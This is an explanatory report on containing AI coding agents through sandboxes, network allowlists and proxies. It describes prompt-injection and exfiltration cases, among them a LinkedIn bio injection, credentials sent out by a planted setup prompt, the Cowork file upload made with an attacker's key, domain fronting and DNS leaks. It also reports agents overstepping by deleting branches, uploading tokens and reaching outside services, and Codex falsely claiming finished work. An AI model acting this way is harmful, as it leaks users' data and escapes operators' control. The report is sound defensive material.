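# Sandboxed AI agents with controlled external effects

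## What the design is and which problem it answers

A sandboxed AI agent with controlled external effects is an AI system that can run any command inside an isolated computer, while software beyond its control limits what it can affect outside that computer. These limits cover network traffic, the use of keys and passwords, and changes that outlast the session. The main example is cloud coding agents, which write and test software on a remote server and return the result. The design is a compromise between giving an agent all of its user's access and giving it only a few fixed operations.

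### The agent and a routine job

In this report, an agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as Willison (2025) defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, which usually includes a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which chooses again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Because the model produces only text and other software turns that text into action, engineers can place a limit at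 that step that holds whatever the model writes.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to upgrade a dependency in a private repository, run the tests and open a pull request. The dependency is a package of other people's code that the project relies on. The repository holds the project's files and their history, and a pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before they merge it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) uses almost the same job to introduce a sandbox that Ghosh designed, and points out that the job requires three things, each of which can also be used to do harm.

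The agent can't do this job without network access, credentials and a way to return its work, and each of these creates a risk. It needs the network to download the new version of the package, but any connection that brings a package in can also carry the company's source code out. Credentials are keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder act on another system. Here the agent needs at least a token for GitHub, the service that hosts the repository, and an agent that can read a token can send it to anyone. The files the agent returns may include changes to the project's automation scripts, which a server runs on the next upload, so a bad edit can execute later on a machine the agent never touched.

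### Three ways to deploy it

The simplest choice is to give the agent full access to the files, network and credentials its user has. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation describes the two settings this takes in Codex. `danger-full-access` removes the file and network boundaries, and the other setting lets the agent run without stopping for approval. This works very well for the dependency job, because the package manager, the tests and the upload to GitHub all behave as they would for the developer. But the agent can also reach the developer's other projects, login keys and company services. Security engineers call the most damage an agent could do with its access its *blast radius*. Under full access, that is roughly all the damage the developer could do, at machine speed.

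Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on users' own machines between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. The reports show how far damage spreads when an agent works among its user's files, but not how often it occurs, because uneventful sessions go unreported. Some of the agents also had approval prompts or partial sandboxes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of full access.

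At the other extreme, a narrow interface gives the agent a short list of fixed operations, such as "read a file", "edit a file" and "open a pull request". This limits the damage the agent can do, and a reviewer can see the limits from the list. For some work this is the right choice. Anthropic, for example, considers an agent that can only read a database safe to deploy far more widely than one that can write to a live database. But a narrow interface suits the dependency job badly. If a test fails after the upgrade, the agent may need to search the logs, try an older version or write a throwaway script, and nobody can list these steps in advance. The interface also stops being narrow if it includes a "run the tests" operation, because tests execute whatever code the project and its new package contain.

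In practice, coding agents also get a shell. Zhong and colleagues compared six major products and found that their built-in file tools cover a fixed set of operations, so the agents use the shell for the rest. This makes the restrictions on the built-in tools ineffective. In 77 of the reports, the shell offered a way around a rule on a built-in tool. For example, an agent that could not read a file with the tool printed it with a shell command.

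A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that the agent can use as a general-purpose computer, while software the agent does not control restricts its contact with everything outside. In the cloud version described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, each session has full access to its own server, but sensitive credentials, such as those for the repository, stay off that server. In the dependency job, the agent works on a copy of the code. It can install packages, break the installation and start over without asking, because the machine is disposable. Software outside the sandbox lets the agent reach the package server but not arbitrary addresses, supplies the GitHub token without showing it to the agent, and holds the proposed change until someone has checked it. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI applies a version of the network rule to its own staff's agents, allowing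 expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

*Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), similarly divides permissions into reading, editing inside a sandbox, and full access. The top tier includes credentials and network access, and the survey recommends that a person approve every action in it. In the dependency job, editing and testing belong in the middle tier, but the pull request needs a credential, which belongs in the top one. Controlled external effects allow that one use of the credential without granting the rest of the tier.

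### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) groups the security risks of agents by source: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. A careless developer might, for example, tell the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log: one agent deleted branches (parallel lines of work) from a remote repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal beyond what the user had authorised.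 Better models don't straightforwardly solve this problem. Anthropic says they make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

External attackers can use conventional attacks on the software around the agent, or they can use prompt injection, which is text that contains an attacker's instructions and steers an agent that reads it. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a harmless case. A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a note to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to address the developer as "My Lord" and to write in the English of about the year 900. One recruiter's message did both. The recruiter's software was supposed to treat the profile as information about a candidate, but it followed the instructions in the profile.

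The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed SQL injection by having the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. In the dependency job, the hostile text could be in the new package's release notes or in an error message.

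The attack's success rate now varies widely between models. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The attacks had been tuned against an older Anthropic model, so the comparison between companies calls for some caution. The low rate also applies only to a fixed set of attacks, and a determined attacker can keep trying new ones.

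Model mistakes are probably a more common source of harm than attackers, though attackers are discussed most. Zhong and colleagues traced 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to a model choosing a wrong action, and only 21 to prompt injection. The true gap may be smaller, because a stolen key often leaves no trace and so is less likely to be reported than a deleted folder.

These sources of harm can also combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like ordinary setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so defences based on what the user wants had no grounds for blocking it. Anthropic concludes that only the environment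 could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection. The sandbox's main attraction is that its boundary doesn't depend on identifying who originated a harmful action.

### Why approval prompts wear out

An alternative is to have a person approve each risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started this way. It could read files without asking, but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they answer. Users approved about 93% of prompts, according to the product's usage data. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

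Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. An experiment in the same August publication provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and at one point swapped a clearly dangerous command into a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces human approval with an automated check. Low stakes could explain a low refusal rate overall, but they don't readily explain the fall, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

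Research from outside the company supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overreached, a human had explicitly approved the action. Drawing on their own 18 interviews and survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

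Even an alert reviewer often lacks the information to decide whether to approve a request. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious dependency. The prompt shows an ordinary build command. If the user approves it, the package's build script reads the user's login key and changes the shell settings, with no hint of either in the prompt. Our developer would face the same prompt when upgrading the package.

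Fatigue also leads people to supervise agents less. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that permit whole classes of commands, or approve things they don't understand. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with the prompts switched off. So for many users the realistic alternative to a sandbox is no supervision of individual steps. Attackers may also try to tire reviewers out, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

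A sandbox addresses the problem by making most permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic confined Claude Code's writes to the project folder and turned the network off by default, prompts fell by 84%. A person or, increasingly, a second model has to decide on the remaining requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

### An old problem with a new kind of program

The problem of confining an untrusted program is much older than AI agents. The computer scientist Butler Lampson named it the confinement problem in 1973. Confining an agent is harder because its user wants it to do a great deal, can't predict which commands it will run, and lets it read text from strangers, which may redirect it.

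The design's value depends on what still gets through the controls and how much of the usefulness of full access the agent keeps. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box decides which outside computers an agent may contact but does not judge what the agent sends them. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox led users to turn it off.

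## Building the isolated environment

Before a cloud agent starts a job, the provider must set up a computer, copy the code onto it and install the project's tools. How the provider does this determines what the agent can reach later.

### One session from start to end

Suppose our developer submits the dependency job to Claude Code in a web browser. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session gets a new virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. It runs Ubuntu Linux with about four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, and comes with common programming languages, build tools and databases. Anthropic's software then copies the repository onto the machine. It doesn't copy tools and settings that exist only on the developer's laptop, so the agent has little beyond the preinstalled software and what the team has committed to the repository.

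Next, the developer's setup script installs whatever else the project needs. It runs with administrator rights before the agent starts, and if it fails, the session doesn't start. OpenAI has the same rule for agents it hosts. After the script first runs, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk and starts later sessions from it for about seven days, so they can skip the installation. Because the snapshot dates from before the agent started, any damage the agent does to its own installation doesn't carry over to later sessions, but a malicious package installed by the setup script would.

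Setting up the environment can take far longer than starting the machine. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that setup for an Elixir project often took 13 minutes or more, so a change of a few lines took 15 minutes. This is one complaint about a heavy project, but it suggests why saving a fraction of a second on start-up rarely matters in a cloud session. Anthropic's snapshot helps only if the setup script finishes within roughly five minutes.

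A separate setup phase also lets the provider allow more network access during installation than during the agent's work. When OpenAI launched its cloud version of Codex in May 2025, the container had internet access while it copied the repository and installed dependencies, and lost it once the model took control. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that hostile text could then enter only through the repository, its dependencies and whatever the user had configured. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, internet access during the agent's phase is still off by default, but users can now turn it on and customise it.

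This split suits a bug fix better than our dependency job. An agent that loses the network before it starts can't download the new package version, unless the developer has put that version in the setup script. Anthropic's default avoids the problem by keeping package servers reachable throughout. The split also doesn't make installation safe, because a malicious package can run its own install script while the network is still on.

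Once setup is done, the agent edits the code and runs the tests. Anthropic explains that the agent pushes its branch to GitHub when it reaches a stopping point. The session stays open for follow-up requests. After a period of inactivity, Anthropic reclaims the machine. A developer who reopens the session gets a new machine and the old conversation, but any command that was still running is lost.

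### What the agent can do inside

Besides editing files and running commands, the agent can start a database and launch the project's own services. If the upgrade breaks a test that needs a database, the agent can therefore reproduce the failure. The machine's resources are limited, so it may stop a large build that needs much more than its 16 GB of memory.

This freedom lets the agent check whether its change works. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, the documentation for a competing coding agent, argues that agents are only as capable as their environments, because they need to run tests and query services to verify their work.

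Test results also give the developer evidence beyond the agent's own account. In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. After OpenAI trained it against this habit, the share of synthetic impossible tasks that it correctly said it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. Codex also links its claims to the terminal logs of the commands it ran, so that developers can check them.

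### Four ways to isolate the agent

An operating system's kernel is the program that controls the hardware. Other programs use *system calls* to have the kernel open a file, start a process or send data over the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A *process sandbox* runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host computer, while the host's kernel blocks anything outside a policy. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the system, and Landlock restricts the files and network ports a process can use. A *container* has its own files and libraries but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's system calls. A *micro-virtual machine*, such as Firecracker, has its own full kernel and only a few simulated devices,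 and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host.

Wang and Zheng (2026) compare the start-up times of these methods in *Sandlock*. They measured only Docker, the most common container system, and Sandlock, their own process sandbox. Their figures for the other methods are approximate.

| Method | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Start-up time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
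| Process sandbox | The host's | About 6 ms (Sandlock) or 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Someone must list the host files and tools the agent needs |
| Docker container | The host's | About 300 ms | Someone must build and maintain disk images |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as a program on the host | About 200 ms | Slower system calls and problems with some build tools |
| Firecracker | Its own | About 100 ms | The host must support hardware virtualisation |

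Ghosh gives a slightly longer time for Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Getting a usable machine takes longer. Ghosh's main test of Tracekit Box takes 28.5 seconds to download a disk image, boot the machine and perform 13 checks.

Isolation can also slow programs after they start. Wang and Zheng ran the Redis database on a six-core Linux workstation. It handled about as many requests per second under Sandlock as with no isolation, but about 76% as many under Docker. But when Sandlock's policy depended on the destination of network traffic, each small message and reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker added no delay. The added delay hardly matters for an agent whose calls to a model take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

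Whichever method an operator chooses, a flaw in the kernel or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can let code escape.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock is a process sandbox that works without administrator rights. The kernel enforces every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and hands it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can refuse the call or carry it out itself. It uses its own copy of the address, so the program can't pass the check with one address and then substitute another.

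This allows the rules to change partway through a job. In the dependency job, the installation needs the network but the tests may not. The supervisor can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run, much as Codex did after setup. Wang and Zheng use a program's name only as a signal to tighten the rules. They warn against blocking programs by name, because hostile code can rename them.

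Sandlock can also hold file changes in a separate layer until the user keeps or discards them, and it can split a job into stages with different permissions. For instance, one stage could read private data without network access, while another uses the network but can't read the data. A hijacked first stage could still influence the second through the output it passes on. Sandlock correctly allowed or blocked the action in all ten checks in its evaluation, but these were fixed cases chosen by its designers, and no attacker tried to get around them. Its memory limits are also weaker than the kernel's, and a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the host's memory may get past them.

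### Process sandboxes or virtual machines

Vendors disagree about how to isolate agents that run on a developer's own computer. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that process sandboxes cover only the agent and not the whole environment it needs, so the agent keeps interrupting the user to ask for access to the host when it installs packages or runs code. It also says that process sandboxes work differently on different operating systems. Docker was announcing a competing product and offered no measurements. At the time, that product ran agents in containers inside a single virtual machine. It now runs them in micro-virtual machines.

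Wang and Zheng argue the opposite. They consider containers and virtual machines too slow and cumbersome for an agent that may run dozens of short commands a minute. Their argument is stronger the more often the software creates a new sandbox. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would take about nine seconds of every minute, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. But a product that starts one container or virtual machine per session has this start-up delay only once.

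The evidence on interruptions is mixed. Permission prompts fell sharply once Claude Code had a process sandbox, which counts against Docker's claim that the prompts are constant. But some of the sandboxes in Zhong and colleagues' reports blocked ordinary work.

Docker's point about operating systems has better support. Anthropic's process sandbox protects certain sensitive files, including scripts that git runs automatically. On macOS, the sandbox checks for these files at every write, but on Linux it lists them only once, at launch, so it misses those in any repository the agent creates later.

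A process sandbox may also leave out parts of the agent. The one built into Claude Code confines shell commands, but file-editing tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools) still run directly on the host. Anthropic says this sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work. It also offers a version that wraps the whole program, so the gap comes from how Anthropic applied the sandbox rather than from process sandboxing itself.

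A virtual machine still separates the agent from the host more strongly, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend one for a server that runs code from several customers who may attack each other. But in Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, and the flaws were in the custom software around it. So on a developer's laptop, it probably makes sense to check which parts of the agent the sandbox covers before considering which kernel it uses.

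### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different method in each of three products, and chooses partly by how well the typical user can supervise the agent.

The chatbot at claude.ai runs its code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. But the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on the user's files.

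When Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, it uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap to restrict file writes and network access. Commands can still read the developer's other files. If the agent needs an exception, it asks the user. This relies on the user understanding shell commands, which Anthropic considers reasonable to expect of developers.

Anthropic put Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, in a full virtual machine because it doesn't expect the agent's users to judge shell commands. The virtual machine can access a folder the user picks and a configuration folder, but no other files on the host. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained complete control of the virtual machine.

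### Where the agent loop runs

The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, can be inside the sandbox with the agent's commands or outside it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved the harness out of the sandbox in its service for running customers' long tasks. At first, the harness, the session's history and the agent's commands shared one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Code the agent had written also ran in the same container as the agent's credentials, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got the agent to read its own environment.

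Anthropic moved the harness and the history out of the container. The harness now sends commands to the container and gets text back, as it would with any other tool. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model and can start a new container. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may not need. The median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

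A harness inside the sandbox also needs a connection to the model. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep one even when the user turns network access off, and Anthropic warns that data may leave through it. The sandbox doesn't need this connection if the harness runs outside it.

A harness outside the sandbox can be dangerous if it can let commands run unconfined. When Claude Code runs locally, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive prompt injection, or a tired user who clicks "approve", can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running the harness inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside it could grant an exception.

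Running the harness inside the virtual machine made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole application stopped working, and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the harness out but kept the agent's code inside. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.

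That argument covers only code that runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of it, partly because some need to work with databases or other programs on the host. The servers now run like any other software the user installs, and company administrators decide which ones to allow.

Research on other agents suggests that separating the harness from the rules matters more than where the harness runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source personal assistants, including the popular OpenClaw. All four enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took control of that code might also be able to change the limits. The study left out coding agents because their environments are more tightly controlled, so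 it doesn't show how common the problem is among them.

### Which files the agent gets

A cloud agent works on a copy of the project, but a desktop agent often works on the original files because its software *mounts* a folder from the host. Mounting makes the folder appear inside the sandbox, and any edit there changes the real files.

Cowork offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The no-delete setting prevents one common accident, but an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. The software must also follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks whether a location is allowed. Otherwise, a link in an approved folder could lead outside it.

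Changes an agent makes to some files can cause harm after the session ends. Anthropic warns that if the agent can write to Claude Code's configuration, it can leave behind commands or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. This can happen even if the sandbox works perfectly during the session.

Copying avoids direct damage to the originals, but someone still has to decide what to copy. Tracekit Box leaves out the repository's version history and files that usually hold credentials. Claude Code can upload a repository from the developer's computer. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest passwords or keys, but on Windows it uploads them. It uploads committed keys on every system.

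Agents in the same environment can reach the same files and credentials, so OpenAI tells customers who run agents on their own infrastructure to separate environments by user or workload.

### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. The agent ran in a virtual machine that isolated it from the host, and the monitoring software had no access to the inside of that machine. On the host, all of the agent's commands appeared as one hypervisor process.

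Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If a malicious package ran during our developer's tests, the company might learn about it only when someone read the logs. This is less of a problem with a process sandbox, because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host, where monitoring software can normally detect them. Tracekit Box records each connection and file change that crosses the boundary, but not everything the agent runs inside.

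## Controlling what leaves over the network

An agent that can connect to any address can send the private repository to anyone, even if its machine is perfectly isolated. Operators therefore also control *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. They usually do this with an *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact.

### The settings in use

Cloud coding agents offer several settings between no network and the whole internet. For the dependency job, they would work out like this:

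| Setting | Effect on the dependency job | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The agent can't download the new version | Nothing, except over a connection the provider keeps open for the model |
| Network during setup only | The job works if the setup script installs the new version | Whatever the setup script, or a package's install script, sends |
| Allowlist | The job works if the package server is on the list | Whatever the listed servers will accept or pass on |
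| Allowlist, downloads only | The download works, but direct uploads fail | Data hidden in the address of a download request |
| Cached web search | The agent can read about the new version but can't download it | Search terms, which go to the search provider |
| Full internet | The job works | Anything the agent can read |

The downloads-only setting restricts HTTP methods, the verbs that begin every web request. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI lets users limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which ask a server for information. This blocks methods such as POST and PUT, which normally send data to the server. Installing a package mostly needs GET. The limit doesn't stop every leak, because a program can also put data in the URL it requests.

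Web search is separate from the network access that the agent's commands have. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default searches an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to put hostile text in front of the agent. It should also prevent the agent from leaking data through page requests, since reading a stored copy sends nothing to the site that published the page. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If the user gives Codex full access, search switches to live pages unless the user also changes the search setting.

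OpenAI illustrates the risk of an open network with a bug report. A user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub, and the issue includes instructions to run a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. The command actually sends information about the latest commit (the most recent saved change to the code) to an outside server. It works with full internet access, but fails if the network is off, if the allowlist leaves out that server, or if the agent may only download. This is an easy case for a filter because the data goes to a server the job has no reason to contact.

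### What Codex and its competitors allow by default

OpenAI first let agents in the cloud version of Codex use the internet in June 2025, with access off by default. Users who turned it on could start from an empty allowlist, choose the "Common dependencies" preset, or allow every domain. OpenAI supplied the preset because finding the right domains can take trial and error. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought the approach sensible but noted that the preset contained 71 domains, any of which might offer an unexpected way to leak data.

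VeitB (2026) has since announced a new version of the product in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, posted on OpenAI's forum on September 30. Users can set up its environments once and reuse them. *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (CodeReport Global, 2026), a guide to that version, recommends starting with either "Package managers" or "Custom domains only" and adding domains as needed. Company administrators can restrict access further. The guide doesn't specify whether internet access is still off by default, so a team that switches should check the setting before giving the agent any work.

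Anthropic and GitHub start from an allowlist instead. New environments for Claude Code's cloud sessions use a setting called "Limited" by default, which allows access to package servers and a default list of other domains. Anthropic says a change to this setting reaches running sessions within about a minute, so a team that notices a problem can cut off access without ending the session. GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot cloud agent by default and supplies a recommended allowlist. GitHub also has a system for running agents in automated workflows. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, that system's default allowlist covers basic infrastructure, including certificate servers, Ubuntu and common package mirrors, and a project can add ready-made lists for languages such as Python.

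These defaults suit the dependency job, but they also leave many destinations open during jobs that need none of them.

When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, its commands have no network access by default. If the user turns the network on, commands can connect to anything, because the filter for their traffic is a separate setting that is also off by default. A developer who wants to reach one package server could therefore give commands access to the whole internet by accident. The filter's allowlist starts empty, but adding a single asterisk permits every public host that the user hasn't explicitly blocked.

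### One request through a filtering proxy

The program that enforces an allowlist is usually a *proxy*, which relays the agent's network requests and can check, change or refuse them. Ghosh describes the proxy in Tracekit Box in unusual detail. The virtual machine has no network card, so every connection has to go through a proxy on the host. Suppose that the package manager in the dependency job asks for `registry.npmjs.org`, a server that distributes JavaScript packages:

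1. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist.
2. It looks up the name's numeric address, using the host's connection. The virtual machine can't make lookups itself.
3. It checks that address. It refuses addresses on private networks, the host's own addresses, and the special addresses from which cloud servers fetch their configuration and often temporary credentials. The allowlist can't override this check.
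4. It asks the signer, a separate program that the agent can't reach, whether to go ahead. The signer applies its own policy and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked.
6. The package manager's first message names the server it wants an encrypted connection with. The proxy compares this name with the one in the original request, and refuses the connection if they differ or if the message hides the name. Only after this does it forward any data.

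If the name isn't on the allowlist, the connection can wait up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

The fifth step guards against *DNS rebinding*. DNS translates internet names into addresses, and in a rebinding attack the owner of a name changes its address between the check and the connection. The local proxy in Codex also refuses names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that this check only reduces the risk of rebinding, because the proxy doesn't tie the connection to the address it checked. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to add controls at a lower level of the network.

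Name lookups can leak data too, because each request reaches whoever runs the name server for that domain. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026. With no attacker involved, a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box closes this path by keeping lookups out of the virtual machine. For the same reason, the proxy doesn't look up an unlisted name until the signer and a person have both allowed the connection.

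### What the proxy can see in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic now uses HTTPS, which encrypts the requests and responses between the program and the server. A proxy that relays this traffic without decrypting it can read the host, the port and the server name in the opening message, and can measure how much data passes. It can't read which page or function the program requested, which account it used or what it sent. The HTTP method is also encrypted, so a downloads-only rule works on HTTPS only if part of the filter decrypts the requests.

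Claude Code's built-in proxy for local use doesn't decrypt traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies, and warns that sandboxed code may be able to reach unlisted hosts through *domain fronting*. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host on the outside of an encrypted connection and a different one inside. Tracekit Box's comparison of names catches a mismatch on the outside, but the proxy can't check a name that appears only inside unless it decrypts the connection.

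Anthropic recommends that users who need stronger guarantees supply a proxy that decrypts traffic. The proxy presents its own certificate to programs in the sandbox, which the operator has configured to trust that certificate. It reads each request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts traffic only for hosts where it has to replace a placeholder key with a real one, but the operator can extend this to every permitted host.

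Decrypting traffic can rule out some kinds of connection, and it creates a security risk. On hosts where it swaps keys, Tracekit Box refuses WebSockets, which programs use for continuous two-way communication, and partial responses, which some programs use to resume a download. A decrypting proxy also handles the contents of every request in readable form, so an attacker who took it over would gain a great deal. Ghosh limits this danger by giving each sandbox its own certificate authority, whose certificates are valid only for the hosts whose traffic the proxy needs to read.

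A proxy that can read all traffic still needs a rule for distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones. The two can be hard to tell apart when they go to the same server and use the same function.

### The Cowork leak

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`. An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could use that entry to steal a user's files.

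The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies which Anthropic account a request belongs to. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy let the requests through because their destination was on the allowlist.

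The attack did not break the virtual machine, and the agent contacted only approved servers. Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, which is normally a strong protection, but that didn't help here because the attacker had supplied a key. Uploading a file is a normal use of the service, so the proxy had to decrypt the traffic and also check that the request belonged to the right account.

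Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. The proxy rejects a request with an attacker's key, even though the key is valid and the destination is approved. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address on the agent's behalf.

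Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program. It argues that a request's source can be identified only inside the virtual machine, but a proxy on the user's computer that serves a single virtual machine, as in Tracekit Box, could identify it too. An agent with complete control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a proxy running inside it, so a proxy on the host would probably be safer if the product can support one.

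Logs would have been a poor substitute for the fix. Anthropic notes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To detect the leak, an investigator would have to notice that the key used in the call belonged to someone else.

### What an allowlist entry permits

Before this case, Anthropic thought of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now recommends thinking of each entry as a "capability grant" that lets the agent use every function it can reach at that address. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that the agent could use its model also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

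In the dependency job, an operator might add `github.com` to the allowlist so that the agent can open a pull request. But anyone with a GitHub account can also create repositories, comment on other people's projects and publish snippets of text, and an attacker can read any of these that are public. Anthropic's documentation warns that an entry as broad as `github.com` can let data out. Many package servers have a similar problem because anyone with an account can publish a package on them.

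Presets make many of these grants at once. The "Common dependencies" list that OpenAI published for the earlier Codex cloud included GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge, which all host projects for the public, and several servers that accept packages. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* supports Willison's early suspicion about the list, reporting that security researchers have demonstrated leaks through the preset that still work. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in finding such problems, but the Cowork case makes the claim plausible.

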